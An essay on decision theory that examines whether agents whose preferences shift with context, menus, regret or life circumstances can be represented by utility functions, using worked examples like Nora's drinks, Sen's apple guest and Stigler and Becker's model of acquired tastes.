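# Can agents with unstable or context-dependent goals be usefully modelled as utility maximisers?

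## What it means to model an agent as a utility maximiser

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices relate to its beliefs and wants. Its standard model, which economics and much of artificial intelligence share, treats the agent as a utility maximiser. This means the agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and picks the option whose outcomes have the highest number on average. People fit this model awkwardly. Nora, for example, wants cocoa in January and lemonade in July, and she cares about some things, such as her own children, only because of how her life happened to go. Some argue that her wants shift too much for any single function to describe them, while others argue that a function can cover them all if it takes her situation into account.

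### From preferences to numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparison in which an agent ranks one thing above another. Economists used to treat utility as a quantity of pleasure and derive preferences from it, until Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure this quantity accurately and that they would have to use rankings instead. A modern utility function is derived from the agent's ranking. It assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers the outcome with the higher number, but the numbers don't measure a quantity of anything in the agent's mind.

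If Nora can rank a finite list of drinks without gaps or cycles, any numbers that rise with the ranking will represent it. These numbers show only the order, so averaging them makes no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. One option offers even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first option looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the order the same but raises the second average to 5, so the second option now looks better.

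To get numbers with meaningful gaps, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944), following an idea of Frank Ramsey's, turned to lotteries. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Suppose that on a freezing afternoon Nora likes water least, lemonade better and cocoa best. We can set the utility of water at 0 and cocoa at 1. These two values are arbitrary, like the fixed points on a thermometer. To find the utility of lemonade, we offer her a choice between lemonade for certain and a lottery that gives her cocoa with probability p and water otherwise. She takes the lottery at p = 0.9 and the lemonade at p = 0.2, and she is indifferent at some point in between, say p = 0.6. The lottery's expected utility is then 0.6 ×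 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and since she likes lemonade just as much, u(lemonade) = 0.6. If she had been indifferent only at p = 0.95, lemonade would be nearly as good to her as cocoa.

This procedure assumes that she values lotteries at their expected utility, which she might not. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out what has to be true of her preferences for the assumption to hold. There are four conditions, or axioms:

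- Completeness: for any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does when each becomes one prize in a lottery with the same probability and the same alternative prize C, whatever C is.

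Their theorem is that Nora's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if she always ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function u on outcomes. Her preferences have to cover every possible lottery over the outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are lotteries.

Each of the axioms can be disputed. Continuity implies that some small enough chance of death is worth accepting for $10. Many people deny this, yet they cross roads to pick up $10 bills, which carries a small risk of death. Whether completeness holds depends on what a preference is. If it is a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically, because a person who has to pick will pick something. But most philosophers hold that a preference is a judgement that one thing is better. On that view completeness can fail, because a person may have no view on whether losing the pyramids of Giza would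 be worse than losing the giant panda.

The theorem does not imply that agents calculate expected utilities. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz points out that a musician who tried to compute the expected utility of each next note would probably wreck the performance. Habits, plans and rules of thumb can all lead to the acts with the highest expected utility, often with less effort than calculation. So the fact that people don't calculate is not an objection to the model.

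The utility function given by the theorem is also not unique. If u represents Nora's preferences, so does au + b for any positive number a and any constant b. If we multiply by 4 and add 1, the utilities of water, lemonade and cocoa become 1, 3.4 and 5, and lemonade is still three fifths of the way from water to cocoa. Ratios of differences in utility stay the same, but the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. We therefore can't compare two people's utilities without further assumptions. Two people might give identical answers about every lottery even if the outcomes range from living hell to a dream come true for one of them and only from bad to fairly bad for the other.

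### What the function ranges over

So far, u has been a function of drinks alone. In July, Nora prefers lemonade to water and water to cocoa, which puts cocoa last. No single function u(x), where x is a drink, can rank cocoa both first and last.

The usual repair is redescription, which means including part of the context in the description of the outcome. Context here is everything about the situation that the description of the options leaves out, such as the weather, how hungry the agent is and what else is on offer. "Lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather" become different outcomes, and the reversal disappears. This is standard practice. In Leonard Savage's theory (1954), the best-known account of choice without given probabilities, one axiom requires an agent to rank outcomes the same way whatever the circumstances turn out to be, which is plausible only if the description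 of each outcome already includes every circumstance that matters. The context can also be social. A polite guest declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the bowl but takes it when there is also an orange. Her choices look inconsistent until the outcome she avoids is described as "taking the last piece of fruit".

Redescribing outcomes creates a problem within Savage's own theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. His theorem requires preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to circumstances, so Nora has to rank even an act that delivers "lemonade in hot weather" on a cold day. The finer the outcomes, the more of these impossible acts she has to rank. Richard Jeffrey (1965) avoided the problem by attaching utility to propositions and leaving out those the agent considers impossible. However, the agent's preferences may then no longer determine a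 single set of probabilities, or a utility function unique up to scale and an added constant.

A contextual utility function puts the same idea in different notation. It is a function u(x, c) that may rank the outcomes x differently in each context c. In the cold, Nora's water, lemonade and cocoa have the values 0, 0.6 and 1. In the heat, say, cocoa has 0, water 0.25 and lemonade 1. Each context has its own scale, so multiplying all the values for the heat by ten changes none of her choices in either context. We therefore can't compare her utilities across contexts from these choices alone, just as we can't compare two people's utilities from their separate choices. To put the values on one scale, we need her preferences between pairs such as lemonade in the heat and cocoa in the cold. These preferences are counterfactual, because she isn't in at least one of the two situations. Anyone who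 says that a single function over situations and outcomes represents her is relying on them.

The utility function can also range over states of the world or over world-histories. A state is the way the world is at one time, and a world-history is a complete course of events, including the agent's own actions and states. Two histories may end with the same £100 in the same pocket, earned in one and stolen in the other. A function over histories can assign them different utilities, which a function of only the pocket's final contents cannot do.

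Histories are expensive, though. With 100 possible states and ten time steps there are 100¹⁰ of them, a one followed by twenty zeros. Computer scientists who design decision-making machines therefore usually assume that the value of a history is a discounted sum of the values of its states:

U(s₁, s₂, s₃, …) = u(s₁) + δu(s₂) + δ²u(s₃) + …

Here δ is a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. The designer now has to store 100 values and δ. The machine's utility no longer depends on how one state led to another, unless the state itself contains a record of it. The most permissive version of the model lets each history have any value. It excludes nothing, because every policy (a rule giving the agent's action after every possible sequence of observations) maximises some function of that kind.

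### Well defined now, stable later

The theorem concerns one set of preferences, and its four axioms don't require Nora to have the same ranking tomorrow. Her preferences could be complete and orderly on Tuesday, and quite different but just as orderly by Thursday. Some of the dispute is therefore a misunderstanding, because Nora can have well-defined preferences at any given time without having a stable utility function.

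A contextual function is a compromise that lets the ranking change while the function stays fixed. This works as long as the context accounts for the change. If Nora permanently stops liking cocoa, and nothing in the weather, her appetite or her company accounts for it, then either the function has changed or the modeller has to add a new variable to c. The calendar date can always be that variable, but a function that takes the date as an argument can fit any change of taste, so it can't be used to predict what she will want next week.

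Some psychologists, including Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1993), hold that people construct their overall preferences when asked for them, and that how the question is put influences the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this view with the more common one, that overall preferences follow from fixed preferences about particular aspects of the options. If the psychologists are right, an agent may sometimes have no ranking to represent until the question is asked, and c must also include how it is put.

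### Four uses of the model

People who argue about utility functions often want to use them for different purposes. Confusion over this led QURI, a research group that tries to write utility functions as computer code, to publish a paper on the subject. *Distinctions when discussing utility functions* separates a best guess at somebody's function, an estimate computed from data, a proposal for what the function should be, and a function that a program optimises. These roughly match four uses: describing past choices, predicting new ones, advising the agent and designing a machine.

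Description is the least demanding use of the model, because the function only has to fit what the agent did, and with enough freedom in c it always can. Prediction requires something that carries over from the recorded choices to the next one. The post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* lists two predictive claims about AI: that the first artificial general intelligence will behave as if it maximises some utility function, and that systems well beyond human level will do so more and more as they improve. Being able to fit a function to past behaviour gives very little support to either claim.

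Utility theory can also be used to give advice, which most sciences don't do. *Rationality, Preferences and Utility Theory* jokes that chemists "offer no advice to benzine molecules". An adviser can grant that Nora's choices violate the independence axiom and still recommend that she obey it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports that experiments have challenged expected utility as a description of choice since the 1960s. Those experiments do not by themselves refute it as a standard for choice. The adviser does face a problem when Nora in July and Nora in January disagree about how to stock the cupboard, because someone has to decide whose utility function counts.

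A designer writes the utility function instead of having to discover it. The function may represent nobody's values and simply be an effective way to get a program to do something. The designer is constrained by how many utilities the function needs. Schwarz imagines a robot that keeps track of 50 yes-or-no facts, which gives 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, more than a quadrillion. If the robot cares about only 20 of the facts, it needs 2²⁰ utilities, about a million. If each of those facts also contributes its value independently of the others, 40 numbers are enough.

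### Three tests of usefulness

Almost any pattern of choice can be made to fit a utility function by redescribing the outcomes, so we learn little from the fact that one exists. Some decision theorists respond by restricting what can count as part of an outcome, for example by weighing how well a description fits the choices against how simple it is. Others accept that no choices could refute the theory, and use it to organise what is known about an agent's beliefs and desires. Even on the second view, some utility functions are more useful than others. The philosopher Don Ross requires preferences inferred from choices to be "nonredundantly relevant to explanation and prediction". Three tests make this standard more precise.

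1. The function predicts choices it was not fitted to. One question about lotteries put Nora's lemonade at 0.6 on a cold day. It follows that she should prefer an even chance of lemonade or water, worth 0.3, to a one-in-four chance of cocoa and otherwise water, worth 0.25. Nobody has asked her about either, and she could turn out to choose the other way.
2. The function is shorter than a list of the behaviour. Ten drinks make 45 pairs, and ten numbers replace 45 recorded choices. A table of u(x, c) can lose this advantage quickly. If Nora met each context once and made one choice in it, the table would need two numbers per choice, one for the drink she took and one for the drink she left, and would be longer than the record.
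3. The function holds in contexts not used in fitting. A plain table of u(x, c) can't even attempt this, because it has no row for a context that nobody has observed.

A contextual function passes the third test if c enters it with some structure. Let t be the temperature in degrees Celsius, and suppose that Nora's utility is 0.02t for water, 0.6 + 0.02t for lemonade and 1 − 0.02t for cocoa. At 0 degrees this gives her January numbers. At 30 degrees it gives 0.6, 1.2 and 0.4, which are her July numbers on a different scale. The formula covers every temperature with two numbers per drink, and it predicts that she will switch from cocoa to lemonade at 10 degrees, although nobody has yet offered her either drink at that temperature. If she still asks for cocoa at 15 degrees, the formula is wrong. The table fitted January and July just as well, but it made no prediction about 15 degrees that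 her choice could contradict.

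## Bread or cereal when butter is missing, and preferences over counterfactuals

When there is butter in the house, Nora has bread for breakfast and leaves the cereal. When the butter has run out, she has cereal and leaves the bread. A function of the food alone fails here, as a function of the drink alone did in January and July. A function of the food and the butter together works:

| | Butter | No butter |
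|---|---|---|
| Bread | 3 | 1 |
| Cereal | 2 | 2 |

Her utility function is simple: dry bread is worth 1, cereal is worth 2, and butter adds 2 to bread and nothing to cereal. On a morning with butter, bread is worth 3, so she takes it over cereal. Without butter, bread is worth only 1, so she takes cereal. The function is the same on both mornings, and only the availability of butter changes.

Money can work the same way. Otto wants money only until he has $5,000. Let his utility be the number of dollars he has, up to 5,000, plus 50 if he takes the afternoon off. He can earn $200 by working this afternoon. If he has $3,000, working gives him a utility of 3,200 and resting gives him 3,050, so he works. If he has $5,000, working gives him 5,000 and resting gives him 5,050, so he rests. His utility function is the same in both cases, though someone watching him might think he had lost interest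 in money.

It also predicts more than his working habits. Suppose Otto has $4,000 and can choose between a certain $600 and an even chance of $3,000. The gamble pays $1,500 on average, but only the first $1,000 of a win is useful to him, so it adds 500 to his expected utility. The certain $600 adds 600, so he should take it. If a burglar takes $1,000 from him after he has reached his target, he should go back to work. If he doesn't, his present wealth is not enough to explain what he does, and the function has to depend on his history, including whether he ever had $5,000.

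### The counterfactual reply

People who think a single utility function can cover shifting wants usually argue that a person's preferences are a ranking of possible worlds, or whole histories, of which foods and sums of money are only parts. Each world includes the food, the butter, the person's appetite and everything else she cares about. Her circumstances determine which worlds she can reach, and she picks the highest-ranked of them. On a butterless morning, Nora can't reach the world in which she eats buttered bread, but that world is still at the top of her ranking. On this view, her choice depends on her circumstances because her ranking covers what she wants in each of them, so a change in her choice doesn't show that her preferences are unstable. To show that, a critic would have to find two worlds that changed places in her ranking.

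I think this reply works for butter, but it assumes that Nora ranks the worlds the same way whichever one she is in, and that assumption can fail. Suppose we ask her to compare being hungry and having bread with being full and having cake. Both alternatives already specify her appetite, so her appetite when we ask shouldn't matter. If she picks the bread when she is hungry and the cake when she is full, her ranking of the two worlds has reversed. A modeller could add her appetite at the time of the question to the description of each world, but, like adding the date, this could explain away any change of preference. There is little reason to expect such a reversal with butter, but more reason to expect one with appetites, attachments and tastes that the circumstances create.

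The reply also relies on preferences between worlds that Nora never chooses between at breakfast. Such preferences are common. For example, a voter prefers one candidate's victory to another's, although no single voter chooses the winner, and the vote would make little sense without that preference.

### Choosing between tables

As with the drinks, Nora's choices within each context don't determine how values compare between the two contexts. Bread and cereal could equally have the values 3 and 2 with butter, and 101 and 102 without it. With these values, she would choose the same breakfasts but would much rather live in a world without butter.

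We can tell the two versions apart by letting her choose where to eat as well as what to eat. Suppose two hotels have the same rooms at the same price and both serve bread and cereal, but the first always has butter and the second never does. On the original numbers, her best breakfast is worth 3 at the first hotel and 2 at the second, so she books the first. On the alternative numbers, it is worth 3 at the first and 102 at the second, so she books the second.

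We can work out exact values from Nora's preferences between hotels that choose her breakfast for her. Suppose one hotel serves only cereal, and another tosses a coin each morning between buttered bread and dry bread. If we set buttered bread at 3 and dry bread at 1, and Nora doesn't mind which hotel she stays in, then cereal is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. If she also doesn't care whether there is an unused dish of butter next to her cereal, cereal is worth 2 in both columns.

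Suppose a hotel takes breakfast orders the night before, and let q be the probability that butter will arrive by morning. Ordering bread has an expected utility of 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q, and ordering cereal has an expected utility of 2, so Nora should order bread if q is more than one half. The alternative numbers give the same threshold, because adding 100 to both foods in the butterless column doesn't change the difference between them. We can therefore infer from her advance orders how strong her preference is in one context compared with the other, but we need her choice of hotel to learn which context she would rather be in.

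This method works only if Nora can choose between the contexts without changing them, and if she has an answer to give. She may have no view about the hotels until somebody asks.

### When the menu is the context

The butter is there or not whatever else Nora could eat. Sometimes, though, the relevant context is the list of options itself. The guest who politely leaves the last apple is an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without knowing something besides the choices, such as her objectives, values or norms. The guest can take nothing (x) or the only apple in the basket (y), and she takes nothing. When the basket holds a second apple (z), she takes y. If C(S) stands for what she chooses from the menu S, then

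C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}.

No utility function over x, y and z fits both choices, because the first requires u(x) > u(y) and the second requires u(y) > u(x). The two choices also violate the standard rule that someone who picks an option from a large menu should pick it from any smaller menu that still contains it. But table manners explain her choices, and we can represent them by assigning a utility of 0 to taking the last apple, 1 to taking nothing and 2 to taking an apple and leaving another.

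Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, represent the guest without redescribing the apples. They add a list of forbidden choices, each of which pairs a menu with an option that a norm rules out on that menu. Here the only forbidden choice is taking y from {x, y}. The guest prefers an apple to nothing at every dinner, and she picks the best option that the norm permits. If the host insists that she have the last apple, and so lifts the norm, this model predicts that she will eat it. The utility function over redescribed apples predicts that she will still decline, unless the modeller described the option as "rudely taking the last apple". However, Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restrictions on the norms, so a modeller could fit any choices by forbidding everything that the agent didn't choose.

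A change in beliefs can explain another of Sen's examples, without a norm or a new kind of outcome. A man would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but he stays at home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine, because he learns something about the household from the offer. Suppose that tea in a house without cocaine is worth 3 to him, staying at home 2, and tea in a house with cocaine 1. If he is at first 90% sure that the house has no cocaine, tea has an expected utility of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. After the offer, tea is worth 1, which is less than staying at home. His utilities for the three outcomes stay the same. As Bossert and Suzumura mention, Luce and Raiffa made a similar point about restaurant menus in 1957.

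A diner who cares about rank is harder to represent. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) describes someone who always orders the second most expensive wine. From bottles at £20, £30 and £40, he orders the £30 one. If the restaurant runs out of the £40 bottle, he orders the £20 one, even though the £30 one is still available. No function of the wine alone fits both choices. A function of the wine and the menu does, but writing it as a table takes a lot of space. Ten wines can form 1,023 menus, and the table needs 5,120 entries, one for each wine on each menu. We can write the same function in one line by giving 1 to the second most expensive wine on the menu and 0 to every other wine. This rule also predicts what he will order from menus he hasn't yet seen.

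The short version gives the diner a utility of 1 at any restaurant with at least two wines at different prices, so it implies that he doesn't care which of these restaurants he goes to. He probably does. He may just have a habit for dealing with wine lists, and such a habit doesn't give him any preference between one list and another. According to the counterfactual reply, he has such preferences, but his orders alone are no evidence of them.

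Regret produces menu effects that are even harder to remove. *Choice Structures in Games* (Galeazzi and Marti, 2023) gives the example of Ida, who can play u, m, c or d in a game against Joe, who can play l or r. Her regret is the gap between her payoff and the best payoff she could have had against Joe's move. She believes the probability of r is between 0.25 and 1, but she can't narrow it down further. She works out each action's highest expected regret across this range and picks an action with the lowest result.

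| Ida's action | Payoffs against l and r | Regrets against l and r | Highest expected regret | Same figure without u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 5, 0 | 0, 3 | 3 | |
| m | 3, 0 | 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| c | 1, 3 | 4, 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| d | 1, 2 | 4, 1 | 3.25 | 1.75 |

With all four actions on offer, u, m and c tie with a highest expected regret of 3. If Ida can no longer play u, the best payoff she could have had against l falls from 5 to 3. Her regret from playing c against l then falls from 4 to 2, so the highest expected regret for c is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, while for m it is still 3. Her choice set shrinks from {u, m, c} to {c}, and m, which was as good as c, is now worse. Galeazzi and Marti conclude that no preference order over the actions can represent her, so they use a choice function, which gives the set of acceptable options for each menu.

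Including regret in the description of the outcome doesn't make Ida an expected utility maximiser. Suppose that her utility falls as her regret rises, and that she has a single probability for each of Joe's moves. If she thinks l is possible, she has to prefer u to m, because u brings less regret against l and the same regret against r. If she is certain of r, she has to prefer c to u. Neither belief gives a three-way tie. The menu effect depends on her having a range of probabilities, because with a single probability and regret measured in payoffs, the action with the lowest expected regret is always the one with the highest expected payoff, whatever else is on the menu. The modeller can still get a utility function by treating "m when u was available" and "m when u was not available" as unrelated outcomes, but would have to use Ida's regret rule to work out their utilities.

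### The price of redescription

If a modeller can always split an outcome in two, the axioms no longer rule anything out. Take Maurice, an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, but he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences form a cycle, so they violate transitivity. Maurice replies that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, and not when the alternative is Rome. If we count these as two outcomes, his order from best to worst is:

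1. home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down mountaineering

This removes the cycle, but the same method would remove any other cycle, whether or not the person had anything like cowardice in mind. If we label every outcome with the menu it came from, no two menus share an outcome, so choices from different menus cannot conflict. A utility function over outcomes labelled this way would fit even the behaviour of a machine that only twitched.

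Broome would allow the split only where it is justified. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out two versions of this restriction. In one, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In the other, a modeller can distinguish outcomes as finely as he likes, but rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them unless the difference justifies a preference. Under either rule, Nora could distinguish buttered bread from dry bread, but she could not avoid a charge of inconsistency by distinguishing bread on Tuesday from bread on Wednesday unless the day gave her some reason to care.

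Under both rules, some preferences are irrational in themselves. This conflicts with David Hume's view that reason can't condemn a preference taken on its own. Moderate Humeans accept Hume's view but still require a person's preferences to be consistent with one another. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) argues that without a rule about which differences matter, this requirement places no limits on the choices people can actually make, so a Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

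Redescription also creates preferences that Maurice could never act on. His new order ranks staying at home, having turned down Rome, above mountaineering. Nobody can offer him a choice between these two, because if mountaineering is on offer, staying at home means turning it down. James Dreier (1996) thinks this kind of preference is the right thing to ask about. If Maurice really cares about what he is turning down, he should be able to say that he has this preference. If he just hadn't noticed the cycle, his preferences are irrational after all.

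Mamou objects that this test can give the wrong answer. He imagines Mauricette, who has the same cycle as Maurice for a different reason. Staying at home means the same to her whatever she turned down, but being in Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. She seems as reasonable as Maurice, yet she needn't have the preference that Dreier asks about. Dreier could widen the test to cover all such pairs, but Mamou replies that this would ask too much of the agent. That is a fair objection to a standard of rationality, but it matters less to a modeller, who only needs to ask about the differences included in the model. The modeller needs evidence that the agent responds to those differences, not Broome's judgement about which ones justify a preference.

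This evidence is harder to get for Maurice than for Nora. She can choose a hotel without changing what breakfast there is like. If Maurice can choose between a friend who will invite him to Rome and one who will invite him up a mountain, choosing the first is already a way of avoiding the mountain, and he may feel like a coward anyway. We could toss a coin to decide which friend calls and ask him which one he hopes for, but we would then be relying on what he says about his preferences, with no choice to check it against. For this reason, Sen's argument that choices alone can't settle questions of consistency seems right to me, although we can still write down a utility function. Experimenters have found many departures from maximisation in ordinary people, so which differences they respond to is a practical question.

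### Utility without complete worlds

Taken literally, a possible world is a complete physical description of a universe, so Nora would need a utility for every arrangement of its particles. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) rejects this view, which he calls reductive utility. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about physical configurations of the universe, and its utility is a function of those configurations that a computer could calculate to any desired accuracy. One difficulty is that Nora cares about bread, so the function would have to identify bread from a description of particles. If she cared about beauty, it would have to detect beauty. Another difficulty is that she can have preferences about breakfast without knowing any physics.

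Demski's other main objection is that requiring utility functions to be computable rules out some preferences that look reasonable. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. We can write a world as an endless string of digits, with a 0 for each day without a press and a 1 for the day of the press. A program that reads the string can output 10 when it finds a 1. But if the string is all zeros, the program never finishes, because no finite number of zeros rules out a later 1.

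To show how utility can work without the reductive view, Demski turns to Jeffrey's theory, which he calls the Jeffrey-Bolker framework. The propositions that have utility are called events here. An event can be as vague as "Nora has bread", and there needn't be any complete worlds underneath it. The utilities do have to fit together. If an event A can happen in two exclusive ways, B and C, then

U(A) = [P(B)U(B) + P(C)U(C)] / P(A).

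Suppose Nora thinks there is a 70% chance of butter if she has bread. Then having bread is worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4 to her, which is more than the 2 for cereal. She could further divide buttered bread into salted and unsalted, but she never has to describe the whole universe. The agent with the button needs only a probability that it will press the button eventually, so it doesn't have to evaluate an endless string either. If that probability is 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and pressing the button now is worth 10. Demski bases his own position more on logical induction, which lets an agent revise its expectations however it likes, as long as nobody can too easily sell it a set of bets that is sure to lose money.

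In a critical review published with Demski's post, the reviewer agrees that utility over particles is a problem but finds the alternative incomplete, because Demski doesn't say what language the events are described in or how the agent should revise the events' utilities when it learns something. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs utility functions that a computer can't calculate. I find the first of Demski's objections more convincing than the second. It means that Nora's preference order may have gaps where she has never drawn the relevant distinctions. The counterfactual reply still holds, since it can do without complete worlds as long as Nora can compare the situations she can think about.

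### Goals as quantifiers

With all the functions so far, the rule is to pick the option with the highest number. Hedges and colleagues let the rule vary as well. Let X be the set of available actions and R the set of possible outcomes. A function p from X to R gives the outcome of each action. Hedges and colleagues call p the agent's context, a narrower use of the word than usual, since p includes things like hunger only if they affect the outcomes. They model the agent as a quantifier, φ, which takes the whole of p as input and returns the set of outcomes the agent finds acceptable. A companion rule, the selection function, returns acceptable actions.

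For a utility maximiser, φ(p) is the set of reachable outcomes with the highest utility. For the wine diner, it is the second-highest price on the list. Both depend only on which outcomes are reachable. Hedges and colleagues call a quantifier context-dependent if it also depends on which actions lead to which outcomes. In one of their examples, a driver likes three beaches equally. One highway goes to the first beach, two to the second and three to the third. He chooses the third because he is less likely to get stuck in traffic. If two of the highways to the third beach closed, he would go to the second, although he could still reach all three.

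Another example is a judge on a panel of three who wants to have voted for the winner and doesn't care who that is. Here p gives the winner for each way she could vote, and she looks for a vote x such that p(x) = x. If both of her colleagues vote for Ann, Ann wins regardless, so the judge should vote for Ann. If they split, her vote decides the contest and either vote will do. Hedges and colleagues complain that a modeller who uses utilities has to solve this problem himself and then leave the judge to choose between a 1 and a 0. This seems too harsh. If the outcome records both her vote and the winner, the modeller can define the utility function in one line, as 1 when they match and 0 when they don't, and leave the judge to work out which votes match.

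Their complaint is stronger when the rules or the goals keep changing. A modeller who writes social norms into the outcomes has to redefine those outcomes every time the norms change. Sen, whom they quote, adds that the resulting preference "need not have any intuitive plausibility". Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2018), in *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games*, point out that with quantifiers a modeller can change one player's goal and leave the rest of the game alone. But quantifiers have the same drawback as unlimited redescription. They can fit any record of behaviour, because the set of acceptable outcomes can be anything in each context. Hedges and colleagues also discuss how to translate a game with such goals automatically into one with ordinary payoffs. For those games, a modeller can use either quantifiers or utilities, whichever is shorter to write and easier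 to change.

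## Two colleges and two marriages, or goals that circumstances create

Some circumstances give people new things to care about, whereas butter only changes what Nora eats for breakfast. A woman who moves to a fishing town may come to care deeply about its harbour, and a man loves his children, whom he would never have had if he had taken a different job. These are coupled goals, which people have because of their circumstances and would lack or lose in others. They are harder to fit into a utility function than Nora's choice of breakfast.

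Suppose John Doe has places at two colleges, A and B, and likes them equally, so he flips a coin. At college A he would get to know a student called Alex, and after a few years together they would fall in love and marry. At college B the same thing would happen with Beth. Either marriage would be happy, and he would care about his spouse more than anything else. It seems odd to ask which college better satisfies the romantic preferences he has when he flips the coin. He hasn't met either person and doesn't know he will, and his preference for one of them will develop through the life they share.

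Someone who doubts that utility theory applies to people can turn this case into an argument:

1. Utility theory assumes that preferences are self-contained. They may take facts about the environment as inputs, but the environment doesn't create them.
2. John's preference for his spouse is not self-contained, because his years at one college or the other create it.
3. So when he flips the coin, he has no romantic preference that one college could satisfy better than the other.
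4. So no utility function can compare the colleges by how well they satisfy his romantic preferences.
5. Many human goals are like this one, so it makes little sense to describe people as maximising the satisfaction of their preferences.

Otto's wish for money up to $5,000 is self-contained because he wants the same thing whether he is rich or poor. It is less clear what John could want at eighteen that would amount to wanting Alex if he goes to college A and Beth if he goes to college B.

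Some coupled goals last only an hour. Suppose a man wakes up still excited about a story he started the day before, and wishes he could spend his life writing fiction. Then he reads some emails about educational games and would rather design those. In the afternoon he discusses philosophy with someone, and now that seems like the best career. He suspects he could be happy in any of the three as long as the people around him and the things he read kept him interested in it.

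If he is right about that, a stable function describes him. It assigns 1 to a pairing of career and environment if the environment supports the career, and 0 otherwise. The function stays the same even as his favourite career changes during the day. It predicts that he would be equally content writing novels in a writers' colony or making games in a games studio, and that he would prefer either to trying to write novels in the games studio. A function of the career and the last thing he read would fit his day just as well, but only someone who knew what he had just read could use it to predict his wishes.

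We might also doubt that these wishes are preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, treat a preference as a mental state that can cause a choice. If a games company had offered the man a contract at noon and he would have signed it, then the emails changed his preferences about careers. If he would have put off signing until he had thought for a week, they only made him enthusiastic. John's love for his spouse passes this test easily, because he will make choices based on it for decades.

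### Fixed needs and accumulated experience

One reply is that marriages and careers are only means to an end. People have a few simple needs, such as food, safety, company and respect, which vary little between people, and the best way to meet them depends on where a person ends up. On this view, at eighteen John wants a happy marriage. He would get it from Alex at one college and from Beth at the other, so a utility function that gives 10 to a happy marriage covers both.

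Stigler and Becker (1977) developed this idea into an economic theory in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. The title is a Latin proverb, usually taken to mean that arguing about tastes is pointless because people's tastes differ. Stigler and Becker instead propose that there is nothing to argue about because tastes are much the same in everyone and don't change. When people's behaviour changes, an economist should look for a change in their incomes or in the prices they face, including some that never appear in a shop.

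In their model, people don't want the goods they buy for their own sake. They use goods, time and skill to produce the things they do want, which Stigler and Becker call commodities. One such commodity is the appreciation of music. Let M be the amount of it a person enjoys, Z everything else he enjoys, t the time he spends listening and S his skill as a listener. Then

U = U(M, Z) and M = M(t, S).

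The skill S is a kind of capital that grows with education and with the music he has already appreciated, and it makes each further hour of listening more productive. The economist Alfred Marshall had written that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. In Stigler and Becker's model, his taste stays the same, but he needs less time to get the same appreciation from music.

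Suppose that an hour of listening at first produces 2 units of appreciation, and after some years produces 5. A unit used to take him 30 minutes and now takes 12, so he enjoys more of it, as people buy more of a good when its price falls. He spends more time listening only if his demand responds strongly to the drop in time per unit. If he used to enjoy 4 units, he listened for two hours. If he now wants 8 units, he needs only 1.6 hours, and if he wants 15, he needs three.

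Stigler and Becker mention "close contact with some persons" alongside cigarettes, alcohol and heroin as things commonly said to create a craving. Their model carries over to John if the commodity is companionship. Suppose an hour with Alex gives John 4 units of it when they hardly know each other and 10 after years of shared jokes and habits, and that the same is true of Beth. At college A, John would end up getting 10 from Alex and 4 from Beth, and at college B the reverse. He would choose a different person at each college, but his taste for companionship would be the same, so we can compare the two marriages directly and find that they are equal.

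The model also makes predictions that a table of changing tastes would not. Some of the time a young person spends on music is an investment in becoming a better listener, and the incentive to invest declines with age because he has fewer years left to benefit. By the same reasoning, John should put more effort into a new friendship at twenty than at eighty. With heroin, each use instead reduces the euphoria that later doses produce. If the user's demand for euphoria hardly responds to its cost, he takes increasing amounts of heroin even though he gets less euphoria. Stigler and Becker conclude that a tax should have a relatively small effect on the use of harmfully addictive goods and a relatively large one on the use of beneficially addictive goods such as music.

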